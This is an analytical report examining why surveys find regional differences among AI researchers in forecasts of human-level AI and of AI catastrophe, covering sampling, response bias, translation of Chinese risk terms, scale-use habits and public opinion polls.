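None of these surveys gives a separate catastrophe estimate for AI researchers in Japan, South Korea, India, Africa or Latin America.

The conference surveys group Japan, South Korea and India with China, so the 10% median for Asia in 2023 could hide large differences between countries. If most of the group studied in China, for example, the median for India could be 2% or 20% without much effect on the overall figure. The results show even less about researchers from Africa and Latin America, since the 2023 regional breakdown of HLMI forecasts includes only 72 people who studied outside Asia, Europe and North America.

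*Future Relations between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, by Ema, Akiya and colleagues, surveyed people in Japan with a stake in AI. It aimed to compare different groups' opinions about AI and human-machine relations and suggest how the groups could work together, not to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

A recent panel from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, does not fill these gaps. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses from April to June 2026. The questions were mainly about how many countries and companies will be able to build the most advanced AI by 2035, and how well governments will coordinate their rules. Most respondents were foreign policy experts, and only 17% of those who named their main field worked in AI or computer science research.

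Brandt and Segal compare answers by age but not by region. A regional comparison would have been almost impossible because 84% of the 232 people who gave details about themselves were based in North America. About 12 were in Europe, seven in East Asia and the Pacific, and at most two each in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America.

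## Who is in the samples

The regional figures cover only researchers who published at certain venues, had a working email address and chose to answer. If these conditions exclude different kinds of researchers in different regions, researchers in two regions could appear to disagree when they actually agree.

### Who receives an invitation

All four conference surveys start from lists of authors at venues that publish in English. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names but had working email addresses for only about 85% of them. The published results don't break down the rest by region.

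Many more researchers in every country never make the list, such as an engineer in Shenzhen or Seattle who builds AI products but doesn't publish, or a professor in Osaka who publishes only in Japanese. This matters for regional comparisons if selection is stricter in some countries. If getting a paper into NeurIPS takes more ambition or better foreign contacts in one country than in another, the survey compares a narrow elite from the first with a broader group from the second.

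### Where respondents studied and where they work

Many people with Asian first degrees have also emigrated, which is a second filter. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) uses the 2019 survey to study where AI researchers live and might move. It has country-of-residence data for 452 respondents.

| Country of residence, 2019 | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 209 | 46% |
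| United Kingdom | 54 | 12% |
| France | 25 | 6% |
| Canada | 22 | 5% |
| Germany | 22 | 5% |
| Switzerland | 22 | 5% |
| China | 21 | 5% |
| All others | 77 | 17% |

Of respondents with a known first degree, 39% had earned it in Asia, but only 12% of respondents worked there. More than two-thirds of the Asian-educated group must therefore have left, so the "Asian" timelines of 2019 come mostly from emigrants.

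These figures are seven years old, and the pattern may have changed a lot. Among respondents with a Chinese first degree, 53% put their chance of moving to China within three years above 25%. If many did move, the Asian-educated group in the 2023 survey included more people living in Asia. Grace and colleagues give regional results only by first degree, so their figures don't show how many did.

### Comparing people who moved with people who stayed

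Comparing many researchers who moved abroad, for example from Beijing to California, with former classmates who stayed would help separate the effects of education and workplace on their estimates of AI catastrophe.

Suppose that researchers who studied and work in Asia expect HLMI in 30 years, and those who studied and work in North America expect it in 60. If researchers who moved from Asia to North America expect it in 35 years, upbringing or education would explain the difference better than place of work, because they have the same employers, newspapers and colleagues as the researchers who say 60. If they expect it in 55 years, place of work would look more important.

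However, people choose whether to move. Someone who expects powerful AI soon has an extra reason to go where the leading companies are, so Lin may have disagreed with Wei before leaving Beijing. Zwetsloot and colleagues found that 91% of respondents would weigh professional opportunities when considering a move and 66% would weigh the destination's political climate. Emigrants may therefore differ in ambition and politics from their classmates who stayed, and either could be related to their views on AI. A survey that questioned the same people before and after they moved would largely avoid this problem. Researchers could also check whether people who left Asia 20 years ago give answers closer to those of North Americans than people who left last year do.

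The 2019 survey recorded both the country of first degree and the country of residence, so its team could compare people who studied in Asia and stayed with those who moved away, but the result would be very imprecise. Of the 289 people with usable forecasts, 94 had studied in Asia. If the same proportion of them had left as in the whole sample, about 65 had moved away and about 30 had stayed. Given how much forecasts varied, the comparison would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if one group expected a wait more than twice as long as the other's. The gap between respondents educated in Asia and those educated in North America was smaller than that, with a ratio of about 1.6.

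The surveys in China reached people who stayed in the country, but they asked different questions from the conference surveys, and one recruited through WeChat. Combining the two sets of results would therefore not make up for the people missing from the conference surveys.

### Response rates

Asian-educated researchers seem to have been slightly less likely than others to answer the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents, using websites and online profiles to find where they had studied. Asian-educated people made up 30.5% of the respondents and 34.3% of the non-respondents. If region made no difference to who answered, a gap at least this large would appear about 28% of the time (p = 0.28).

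The team could not find a first degree for 8% of respondents and 12.5% of non-respondents. Leaving these people out raises the Asian-educated share to 33% of respondents and 39% of non-respondents, a slightly wider gap that would occur by chance about 10% of the time. With or without them, Asian-educated people were roughly 90% as likely as the average author to respond.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents and found that people in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate. If about 40% of the authors were in Asia, the true figure could be from about 70% to nearly 100%. But the direction is the same as in 2016, and the panel that was surveyed again in 2019 lost a disproportionate number of its Asian-educated members.

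### Payment

Payment may be part of the reason. In 2023, AI Impacts first tried the survey on two groups of 1,003 people, offering $50 to one group and nothing to the other. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts made the same offer to everyone else. Respondents could choose a gift card, a prepaid Mastercard or a donation to one of 15 charities, depending on their country, which the payment service identified from their IP address.

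The invitation warned that respondents in some countries could only choose the charitable donation, because the payment service did not allow them to receive money. Grace and colleagues do not name those countries. If several were in Asia, some researchers there had less reason to take part. The restriction depended on where a person was, not where they had studied, so someone who had studied in an affected country but was now in California could have taken the gift card.

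A charity-only offer could also change who responds. People who don't care about the future of AI might answer only if they receive the $50 themselves, so respondents in charity-only countries could be unusually interested in the subject. That interest may be related to both timelines and catastrophe estimates.

### Correcting for the lower response rate

Asian-educated people were 624 of the 1,609 respondents who forecast HLMI in 2023 and whose undergraduate region is known, or about 39%. If they responded at 84% of the average rate, their share of the respondents is 84% of their share of everyone invited. Dividing by 0.84 recovers the original share:

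624 ÷ 1,609 ≈ 38.8%

38.8% ÷ 0.84 ≈ 46.2%

With an 11-year gap between them and everyone else, raising their share by 7.4 percentage points brings the group mean forward by:

7.4% × 11 years ≈ 0.8 years

The overall date of 2047 would move forward by about ten months. Even if the response rate were 70% of the average, the date would move by less than two years.

The calculation's most doubtful assumption is that a rate for people *in* Asia also applies to people who *studied* there, since AI Impacts and the published paper differ on which group the 84% describes. Suppose it describes people in Asia, half of the Asian-educated respondents live in Asia, and the other half respond as readily as others in the countries where they live. The corrected share would be about 42%, and the mean would move by only 0.3 years.

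The calculation also treats the group forecast as a simple average of the regional dates, but averaging the forecast curves gives only roughly the same result. It assumes, too, that Asian-educated people who did not respond would have given forecasts similar to those of the people who did.

The correction changes the worldwide date but not the 11-year gap, because it only gives the Asian-educated group more weight. A low response rate in Asia cannot by itself make Asian-educated researchers look different from others. If a random half of them had refused to answer, their average forecast would be about the same.

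### When opinions affect who responds

Differences in who responds can create a regional gap in survey results if people's opinions affect whether they answer, and do so more in one region than in another. In the invented example below, 44.5% of researchers both in Asia and elsewhere would put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more. In Asia, worried researchers are somewhat more likely to respond than unworried ones, while elsewhere the two groups are equally likely to respond.

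| | Asia | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would answer 10% or more | 445 | 445 |
| Of these, number who respond | 64 (14%) | 76 (17%) |
| Would answer less than 10% | 555 | 555 |
| Of these, number who respond | 62 (11%) | 94 (17%) |
| **Share of respondents answering 10% or more** | **51%** | **45%** |

Even if AI researchers in Asia and elsewhere had identical opinions, a difference of about three percentage points in response rates within Asia would be enough to make the survey medians differ. If people chose round numbers, the medians would be 10% in Asia and 5% elsewhere, the same as the real medians from 2023. Giving the Asian respondents more weight would not correct this, because 51% of them would still answer 10% or more.

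The bias could also make the gap look smaller than it is, if worried researchers in North America were especially keen to answer the survey.

The timeline gap is much harder to explain by differences in who responded. If Asian-educated and North American-educated researchers had held the same range of views in 2016, Asian-educated researchers with earlier-than-typical forecasts would have had to respond at about four times the rate of those with later forecasts to produce the gap that the regression found. For the smaller gap in 2019, the ratio would have had to be about 1.7. Both figures assume that the logarithms of people's forecasts follow a bell curve. A similar difference in response rates would also have been needed in 2022 and 2023, when the gap appeared again.

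Other evidence makes it less likely that people's views on AI risk strongly affected whether they responded. About 82% of the people contacted in 2023 never opened the survey, so they decided based on an invitation that gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of the 3,270 who opened it, 492 left without answering anything. AI Impacts points out that these 492 people could see only the first three pages, and that extinction first came up on the third. In 2022, AI Impacts tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of organisations known for their concern about AI risk, and saw no systematic difference in response.

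This evidence is reassuring about the survey as a whole, but AI Impacts does not break it down by region. The invitation also hinted more at questions about timelines than at questions about catastrophe. A researcher who thinks advanced AI is a distant fantasy might well ignore an email about the future of AI progress.

AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see how their answers differ from those of the usual respondents. Doing this separately for each region would test the explanation directly. It would be cheaper to compare people who answered the first email with those who needed several reminders, who are probably more like the people who never answered. If reluctant respondents in Asia gave lower extinction estimates than eager ones, but those elsewhere did not, the 10% median would look less trustworthy.

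### Age, employer and research area

Even if everyone invited had responded, the regional groups could differ because they contain different mixes of people. Suppose that, wherever they studied, researchers in companies expect HLMI in 20 years and researchers in universities expect it in 40. If 60% of the Asian-educated group and 20% of the North American-educated group work in companies, and the rest work in universities, the groups' averages will be 28 and 36 years. The eight-year gap would come entirely from the difference in employers.

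A regression can remove this effect only for characteristics it includes. The table shows what the published analyses of timelines have covered.

| Characteristic | 2016 regression | 2019 regression | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Yes | Yes | Checked separately |
| Career length | Yes | Yes | Checked separately |
| Citations | Yes | Yes | Checked separately |
| University or other employer | No | Yes | Checked separately |
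| Conference | No | Yes | Checked separately |
| Familiarity with AI safety | No | Yes | No |
| Research area | No | No | No |
| Country of work | No | No | No |

"Checked separately" means that Grace and colleagues compared, for example, highly cited researchers with others, but did not publish a regional gap adjusted for citations. The 2023 chart for career length covers only about 210 people and the one for citations about 230, although more than 1,700 people forecast HLMI.

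Where respondents worked is unlikely to explain the 2019 gap, in which North American-educated respondents expected to wait about 60% longer than Asian-educated ones. In the full regression by Zhang and colleagues, academics expected to wait about 19% longer than other researchers, and that difference could be due to chance. Even if every North American-educated respondent had worked at a university and every Asian-educated one had worked elsewhere, a 19% difference would be much too small to account for the gap.

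Research area is a more serious omission. Progress has been faster in some areas of AI than in others, and researchers may judge the whole field by their own area. If more Asian-educated researchers worked in an area where machines had recently matched human performance, they might expect HLMI sooner for that reason alone. The 2016 and 2023 surveys both asked about research area, so the survey teams could test this.

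Adding more controls does not always improve the comparison. If studying in Asia makes people more likely to join a company, and working at a company makes them expect AI sooner, controlling for employer would remove part of the real effect of region on forecasts. Age is safer to control for, because where people study does not affect their age.

Grace and colleagues publish regional medians for catastrophe estimates without adjusting for any of these characteristics. They also report that more experienced respondents were less likely to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 58% among all respondents, 54% among those with at least five years in their field, and 48% among those with at least 20. Respondents from a region with more newcomers could therefore appear more worried.

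Differences in experience probably have only a small effect on the gap between regions. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years. If about half had at least that much experience, around 61% of the less experienced half must have answered at least 5%, seven points more than the other half. If 60% of one region's respondents and 40% of another's had under five years' experience, that would create a gap of only about 1.4 points. The extinction medians for 2023 imply a regional gap of at least 5.5 points in the share answering 10% or more. The question and cut-off are different, but for experience to produce a gap that large, about 90% of one region's respondents and only 10% of the other's would need to have under five years' experience.

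## Language, translation and the use of probability scales

Two researchers with the same opinion can give different answers if they understand a question or use percentages differently. In the conference surveys, people who read English as a second language may misread an English question. In the surveys in China, respondents read Chinese, and a Chinese term may not mean quite the same as its English translation.

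### Reading English as a second language

In 2023 the European median on the extinction question matched the North American one, although most people who take a first degree in Europe grow up speaking a language other than English. If reading in a second language raised extinction estimates, it should have raised the Europeans' estimates too. Many Asian-educated respondents may also have been more used to English than the Europeans were, because Indian universities teach technical subjects mainly in English. English could still be a bigger obstacle for Chinese speakers than for Germans. Comparing respondents who studied in China with those who studied in India would help to test this.

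Some people misread questions in 2023. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, which should never fall as the period gets longer. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 forecasts of HLMI and other milestones because the probability fell over time. These came from about 200 of the 2,752 people whose forecasts they checked. Some of these people gave probabilities that added up to 100%, as if they had divided it among the three periods.

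This mistake is hard to spot when the numbers happen to rise. Suppose Wei sees a 20% chance that HLMI arrives in the next 10 years, a 30% chance that it arrives in the 10 years after that, and a 50% chance that it arrives in the following 20. He should answer 20% for 10 years, 50% for 20 years and 100% for 40 years. If he divides 100% among the dates instead, he answers 20%, 30% and 50%, and his forecast appears to reach a 50% chance at 40 years instead of 20. The mistake makes forecasts later, so if Asian-educated respondents made it more often than others, the true gap in timelines would be wider than the published one.

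The extinction question is harder to read than the timing question because it covers both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The answer should be the chance that at least one happens. A researcher who puts extinction at 2%, and disempowerment without extinction at 8%, should answer 10%. If she skips "disempowerment" because the word is less familiar, she will answer 2%. If she takes it to mean any loss of influence, such as leaving most decisions to machines, she might answer 30%.

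A loose reading could therefore explain the higher Asian median, but only if it was more common among Asian-educated respondents. It would also fit their answers to the question about extremely bad outcomes, which doesn't mention disempowerment. Their median on that question was no higher than any other group's. But those answers would also fit if Asian-educated respondents were slightly more worried in general.

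Native speakers can also be unfamiliar with the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many AI experts have little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them are the least concerned about catastrophe. In the 2019 survey, Asian-educated respondents were slightly less familiar with AI safety than North American-educated ones. If unfamiliarity lowers estimates, it would have pulled the Asian median down.

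### Key terms in Chinese

The usual Chinese term for strong AI, 强人工智能, is a literal translation. Zeng and Sun's definition covers both human-level AI and superintelligence. Someone who imagined a superintelligence would probably be more likely to say that strong AI poses an existential risk than someone who imagined human-level AI.

Some respondents also said that strong AI was impossible because machines cannot have consciousness or emotions, though the definition mentioned neither. In English-language philosophy, too, "strong AI" has an older meaning, a machine that really has a mind. Zeng and Sun note that the concept was not widely known in 2021, so respondents may have inferred its meaning from the words.

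*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by scientists and officials in both countries. One of the Chinese search terms was 生存风险, which means "existential risk" but translates literally as "survival risk". In English, specialists also use "existential risk" for disasters that people survive but never recover from. A Chinese reader who takes "survival" literally would leave out such disasters, which would lower a probability estimate. But 生存 can also refer to making a living, and a reader who takes it that way might see a much larger risk. In their English report, Zeng and Sun translate their question in two ways, as "existential risks" and as "a risk to human existence".

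Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control" (失控), according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University. The glossary describes two meanings: a system failing to work as people intended, and people losing the ability to manage a system. A malfunctioning chatbot could fit the first meaning even if its owner can switch it off at once.

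The glossary also applies the term to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which terrorists could obtain with the help of AI. English speakers would usually call this misuse. If a Chinese translation of the extinction question used 失控 for loss of control, some readers might include terrorist attacks and give a higher estimate. The term's breadth may also help explain why uncontrollability was the most common worry in Zeng and Sun's survey.

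Chinese also has a single word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both safety and security. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that few languages separate the two as English does. German doesn't separate them either, so a German translation of a survey would have the same problem.

Translators of Chinese AI documents have to choose "safety", "security" or both. China's national standard for generative AI services, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has "security" in its own English title. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, used "safety" in its translation because the standard is mostly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a translation of a different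 Chinese document, uses both words.

The Chinese term *anquan* can also cover political content. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 technical document that lists content violating "core socialist values" among the main security risks of generative AI, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system. A researcher in Beijing who wants more work on AI *anquan* might therefore be thinking of runaway AI, hackers or banned speech.

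This ambiguity should not affect the extinction question, which contains neither "safety" nor "security". It could matter a lot in a translation of the question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. The English version defines such research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, and gives examples. In 2023, Grace and colleagues added an example about biased AI for half the respondents, and it made no detectable difference to their support. Adding censorship or national defence would change the meaning much more than that example did.

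Chinese and American specialists have begun to compare their definitions of AI risk terms. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposed 20 terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, and each side wrote its own definitions of nine of them. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part in the dialogue, told China Daily that comparing definitions could show where the two sides' perceptions of risk really differ. A survey team could use the same method to choose its wording.

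### Testing whether a question works the same way everywhere

Researchers call a question's ability to measure the same thing, on the same scale, in every group *measurement invariance*. A simple model of how people answer a rating question shows what it requires:

answer = starting point + step × worry

"Worry" is the person's real opinion, which nobody can observe directly. The starting point is the answer that someone with no worry would give, and the step is how much the answer rises for each extra unit of worry. Invariance has three usual grades, each stricter than the one before:

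| Grade | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect worry | The general structure of opinion |
| Metric | Also the step | Differences within each group |
| Scalar | Also the starting point | The groups' averages |

Suppose a survey in two countries asks three questions about AI catastrophe, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Each extra unit of worry raises answers by one point in both countries, but people with no worry answer 0 in the first country and 2 in the second. People whose worry level is 4 will answer 4 in the first country and 6 in the second, so the second country will look more worried even though it isn't. The survey has metric invariance because answers rise with worry at the same rate in both countries, but it lacks scalar invariance because the starting points differ. It can still show whether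 academics are more worried than engineers in each country, because the extra two points cancel out. If the rates also differed, even that comparison would be unreliable. If one question mostly measured distrust of foreign companies in the second country, the survey would also lack configural invariance.

Comparing catastrophe estimates between regions requires scalar invariance, which means that people with the same opinion give the same answers on average, whatever their region. Testing for it normally requires at least three questions about the same opinion. Each respondent in 2023 answered only two questions about catastrophe, in different formats, so researchers cannot run the standard test on those answers.

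Several other methods can prevent or detect these problems:

- **Back-translation.** One translator puts the questionnaire into Chinese, another puts it back into English without seeing the original, and the team compares the two English versions. This would catch a wrong word, but perhaps not 失控, which translates back perfectly well as "loss of control".
- **Cognitive interviews.** An interviewer asks people to explain what they think a question means and how they reached their answer. This could show whether researchers in Beijing and Boston include the same outcomes in "disempowerment".
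- **Anchoring vignettes.** Respondents rate short descriptions of imaginary cases as well as their own situation or opinion. If two groups rate the same case differently, they are using the scale differently, and the team can adjust for it.
- **Random assignment of bilinguals.** A computer decides whether each bilingual respondent sees the question in English or Chinese. Because chance makes the two groups similar, any difference beyond chance comes from the language.

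In the best-known use of vignettes, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government (*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*). The Chinese respondents reported having more say, even though Mexico held competitive elections and China did not. But they also gave higher ratings to imaginary people the vignettes described as having little influence, and once the team adjusted for this, the Mexican respondents ranked higher.

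A vignette for the extinction question could describe a future in which AI systems run every government and people live comfortably but can never take back control. Respondents would say whether this counts as severe disempowerment. If Asian-educated researchers said yes much more often than other researchers, part of the gap in their estimates would probably come from different understandings of the term.

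No survey of AI researchers seems to have used anchoring vignettes or randomly assigned bilingual respondents to a language. Grace and colleagues used a simpler method, testing their new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students, but most of their questionnaire, including the definition of HLMI, dates from 2016. They do not report whether people from different regions understood the questions differently.

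### Preferring the middle of the scale

A response style is a habit of using a scale in the same way regardless of the question, such as staying near the middle. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, looked for such habits among about 5,000 high school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. On seven-point scales, the Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than the North Americans did, and the US students chose the ends most often. The effect was modest and, for all but a few questions, did not change how the countries' averages compared.

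Answers about AI show slight signs of the same habit. For *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 60 people from China and 52 from Germany to rate how likely various scenarios were in the next decade. Native speakers translated the questionnaire. Participants answered on a six-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from −100 (very unlikely) to +100 (very likely). The German average for "AI will destroy humanity" was −54. The Chinese average was no lower than about −38, since the scenario was not among the three that the Chinese participants rated least likely.

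Chinese participants might really have considered extinction more likely, but their average ratings were generally not very low. Their lowest average for any scenario was −42, compared with −63 for the Germans. Chinese answers were also 3% to 14% less spread out than German ones on likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. However, the Chinese participants did not always avoid the ends of the scale, since everyone in that sample who rated the risk of criminals misusing AI chose the maximum. Brauner et al. recruited through friends and colleagues, and only about a dozen people from each country rated any one scenario, so the differences could easily be noise.

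Even a weak pull towards the middle could matter for small probabilities. On a scale from 0% to 100%, an answer of 5% is 45 points below the middle. If a habit of moderation shrank that distance by a tenth, the answer would be:

50% − (0.9 × 45%) = 9.5%

An answer of 10% would become 14%, and an answer of zero would become 5%. So a weak habit could account for the whole difference between the 5% and 10% medians, if it applied to percentages as it does to rating scales. The Asian-educated group should then contain fewer zeros, which anyone with the individual answers could check.

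Answers to the question about five long-run outcomes count against this explanation. A tendency to choose the middle would pull answers towards an even split of 20% per outcome, lowering the usual 25% for a good outcome and raising the usual 15% for a bad one. The Asian medians were instead 30% and 10%, further from an even split than the North American medians.

### Overconfidence

Studies of probability judgement suggest that some Asian groups have the opposite habit. *Cultural Differences in Probabilistic Thinking* (Wright, Phillips and colleagues, 1978) compared British students with students from Hong Kong, Malaysia and Indonesia. In tests of this kind, people choose between two answers to a factual question and then give the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they chose correctly. The Asian students gave more extreme probabilities, which matched their actual success rates less closely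 than the British students' did.

*Probability judgment accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) compared people in China, Japan and the United States using general-knowledge questions. The researchers measured overconfidence by subtracting the percentage of correct answers from the average stated probability. Someone who is 85% sure on average but right only 70% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The Chinese participants were more overconfident than the Americans, but the Japanese were not. This is another reason to be careful with a single figure for Asia that combines China and Japan.

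If the same overconfidence affected extinction estimates, it would lower most of them and raise only those above 50%. Someone who thinks AI probably won't cause extinction might say she is 99% sure of that instead of 95%, so her estimate would fall from 5% to 1%. Overconfidence would therefore hide part of a real gap between Asian-educated researchers and others, at least for those educated in China.

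It could not easily explain the earlier Asian timelines either. In the fixed-probabilities framing, an overconfident person would put the 10% and 90% dates too close together but would have no reason to move the 50% date. In the fixed-years framing, someone who thought HLMI had a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years might write 20% instead, making the forecast later.

Most of these studies are decades old, and none tested AI researchers, who have much more practice with probability than most people. Overconfidence on factual questions may also have little to do with how people estimate the chance of an unprecedented event. The evidence on midpoints would raise Asian estimates and the evidence on overconfidence would lower them, so neither is a good basis for correcting the published medians.

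### How large are the effects of wording?

Answers can differ more between questions than between regions. The table compares these differences for 2023. Except for the 11-year gap, the regional figures are the estimates calculated earlier in this report.

| Comparison | Answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Years to HLMI, fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings | 17 and 34 | 17 years |
| Years to HLMI, Asia and everyone else | about 17 and 28 | 11 years |
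| Share giving at least 10% to extinction, 100-year and loss-of-control wordings | 41% and 51% | 10 points |
| Share giving at least 10% to extinction, everyone else and Asia | 44.5% and 50% | 5.5 points or more |

Question format can have larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in different formats. Those who first saw examples of the odds of rare events gave much lower estimates, and estimates differed between formats by a factor of nearly a million. A change that large would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but the study is a reason not to treat 5% or 10% as a precise measurement of anyone's belief.

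The 17-year difference between framings is not evidence that wording created the 11-year regional gap, because respondents received a framing at random. To produce that gap, the fixed-years framing would have to be about 65 percentage points more common outside Asia (11 ÷ 17 ≈ 0.65). In groups this large, chance would rarely make the shares differ by more than five points, which would change the gap by less than a year.

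But the regions could react differently to the same framing. Both of the invented cases below fit the published totals, using simple averages and rounded figures:

| Years to HLMI | Asia | Everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1: the same gap in both framings** | | | |
| Fixed-probabilities | 10 | 21 | 11 |
| Fixed-years | 27 | 38 | 11 |
| **Case 2: a gap in only one framing** | | | |
| Fixed-probabilities | 17 | 17 | 0 |
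| Fixed-years | 21 | 43 | 22 |

Asian-educated researchers may expect HLMI sooner however the survey asks, or the regions may agree when asked for a number of years and differ only when asked for a probability. A preference for the middle of the scale could contribute to the second pattern, because it would raise low probabilities for the next 10 or 20 years, whereas a question that asks for a number of years has no midpoint. The 2016 regression can't distinguish between these possibilities because it makes the same adjustment for framing in every region. Calculating the 2023 regional gap separately for each framing would distinguish between them.

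## Culture and politics as explanations

If sampling and wording do not account for the regional gaps, researchers in different regions may hold different opinions, or they may differ in what they feel free to say. Culture and politics could cause either. Because it is easy to explain almost any result by culture or politics after seeing it, the table lists what three common explanations predict. Each row compares researchers educated in Asia with those educated in North America.

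| Explanation | Date for HLMI | Chance of an extremely good outcome | Chance of extinction | Who should show the effect most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian cultures are more optimistic about technology | Earlier | Higher | Lower | People raised in Asia, wherever they live now |
| Public debate in China is about applications, not general intelligence | Later | No clear prediction | Lower | People working in China |
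| People in China feel pressure to sound positive about AI | No clear prediction | Higher | Lower | People living in China |
| **Result of the 2023 survey** | **Earlier** | **Higher (15% against 10%)** | **Higher (10% against 5%)** | **Not published** |

All three explanations predict a lower extinction estimate from Asian-educated researchers, but the survey found a higher one. An explanation could still be partly true if another cause outweighs it. Suppose optimism lowers these researchers' estimates by two percentage points and another cause raises them by seven. Their estimates would then be five points higher, and optimism would have narrowed the gap rather than caused it.

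### Public opinion by country

The evidence for Asian optimism comes mostly from polls of the public. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports that 69% of people in China said AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The figures come from University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

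| Country | Share who said benefits outweigh risks |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | 74% |
| China | 69% |
| Egypt | 61% |
| India | 55% |
| South Korea | 49% |
| Japan | 41% |
| Germany | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 37% |
| United States | 35% |
| Canada | 32% |

Japan is much closer to the United States than to China in its views on AI, and Nigeria is more positive than any Asian country in the survey. The results seem to follow economic development more closely than continent. Half of people in emerging economies said the benefits outweigh the risks, against 38% in advanced ones. Brauner and colleagues, who compared opinions of AI in Germany and China, cite an earlier eight-country survey with a similar pattern. In that survey, excitement was the main reaction in India, Brazil and Nigeria, and worry was more common in the United States, Canada and Australia.

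One possible reason is that people who have seen technology improve their lives quickly expect it to keep doing so. The New York Times quotes Afra Wang, a technology writer from China, whose grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock and now has delivery drones flying over her apartment. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces Chinese attitudes further back, to the role of science and technology in rescuing the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse.

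If recent growth is the cause, researchers educated in Japan should answer more like Americans than like researchers educated in China. The conference surveys put Japan and China in the same group, but the 2023 sample might be large enough to compare them if the data include respondents' countries.

Polls also show that people can be both hopeful and worried about AI. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's summary of results for China, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), only 10% of people said the risks outweigh the benefits, but 67% were concerned about negative outcomes. At least 36% must have been concerned while believing that the benefits are greater. Ipsos (2026) found that 83% of people in China were excited about AI, but 79% said they use AI tools without always trusting them. In India, 79% were excited and 63% were nervous.

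In the Melbourne survey, excitement differed by more than 20 percentage points between richer and poorer countries, while worry differed by less than 10. China stands out on both, with more than 80% excited and only 43% worried. In Japan, 37% were excited and 70% worried.

### Does optimism fit the researchers' answers?

Optimism about technology fits two of the three results from 2023. Someone who expects technology to advance quickly should give an earlier date for HLMI, and someone who expects it to do good should give a higher chance of an extremely good outcome. Neither belief would raise an estimate of the chance of extinction.

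Optimism might not lower that estimate much either. Brauner and colleagues found that their 60 Chinese participants were more positive about AI's benefits to society than their 52 German ones. But they also cite a 2022 comparison of the two countries in which Chinese participants accepted AI more readily but feared it no less. If optimism about AI doesn't reduce fear of it, researchers in both regions should give similar extinction estimates. That prediction is closer to the data, but it doesn't explain why the Asian median is higher.

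Brauner et al. also tested how much each group's overall opinion of a possible AI development depended on its perceived risk and benefit. They used a regression in which a larger coefficient means a stronger connection:

| | Risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| China | −0.463 | +0.484 |
| Germany | −0.337 | +0.715 |

The Chinese participants, who were more optimistic, gave risk and benefit about equal weight, while the Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk. The more optimistic group therefore gave risk more weight than the other did. With so few participants, this is only a hint, and it concerns how people judge AI developments overall, not how likely they think extinction is.

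A different cultural explanation that fits better is that people educated in Asia might expect AI to change the world more, for good or ill. They would then give earlier dates for HLMI and higher chances of both an extremely good outcome and extinction, as the survey found. Their median for the extremely bad outcome should also be higher, but it was 5% in every region. The medians might not show a small difference.

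This explanation is easy to invent after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on something else. An analyst with the individual answers from 2023 could add up the probabilities each person gave to the two extreme outcomes. If the explanation is right, the total should be higher in the Asian-educated group, and people who gave earlier dates should tend to have higher totals within each region. The 2019 finding that timelines were almost unrelated to optimism does not settle this, because that survey's score let the extremes cancel each other out.

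### Why public opinion is weak evidence about researchers

National polls include very few AI researchers. The Melbourne survey had roughly 1,000 respondents per country. Even if one in every 1,000 adults were an AI researcher, a typical national sample would include only about one. The survey's results for China could therefore be the same however worried Chinese AI researchers were.

Researchers also differ from the public in ways that affect opinions of AI. Brauner and colleagues cite a survey of 20 countries in which age, sex and education mostly explained people's attitudes. Younger, male and more educated people were more positive. AI researchers in China and the United States may be much more alike in age and education than the two countries' populations are. Brauner and colleagues also cite a study from China, which found that people with a strong personal interest in AI were less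 influenced by media coverage and more critical. If that applies to researchers, national news coverage should influence their opinions less than the public's.
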